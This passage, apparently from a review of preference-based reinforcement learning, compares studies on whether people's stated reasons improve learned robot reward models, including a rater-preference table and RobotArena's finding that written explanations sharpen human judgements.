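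ReCouPLe also relies more on hand-designed features in these tests than its design requires. The reasons for the puck tasks came from the simulator's reward, which is a weighted sum of hand-designed components. A program usually named a component that contributed a lot to the choice. The researchers acknowledge that real people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect, and that the method still needs testing on real robots.

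### Do reasons help when people give them?

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* used reasons from people, though they chose them from a fixed list. For 350 pairs of drives by a simulated off-road robot, they picked the better drive and ticked reasons such as safe clearance or a shorter path. The reward network had to predict both the choice and the reasons. Three raters then compared the resulting robots without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they preferred each robot, for two strengths of the learned reward:

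| What the reward model learned from | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices, with a penalty for large or jumpy rewards | 68% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 67% | 80% |

Reasons helped a great deal when nothing else constrained the reward model. But a simple penalty that needed no extra answers worked at least as well, and adding reasons to it didn't improve the ratings further. Three raters are too few to be conclusive, but future tests of reasons should include such a penalty for comparison.

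Asking people for reasons may also improve their choices, even if the robot can't understand those reasons. In *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers compared videos of robots and had to explain each choice in writing. The researchers found that this requirement made the judgements more accurate, although they used only the choices to rank the robots. In Basu and colleagues' pilot, people also compared drives more reliably when a question about features followed.
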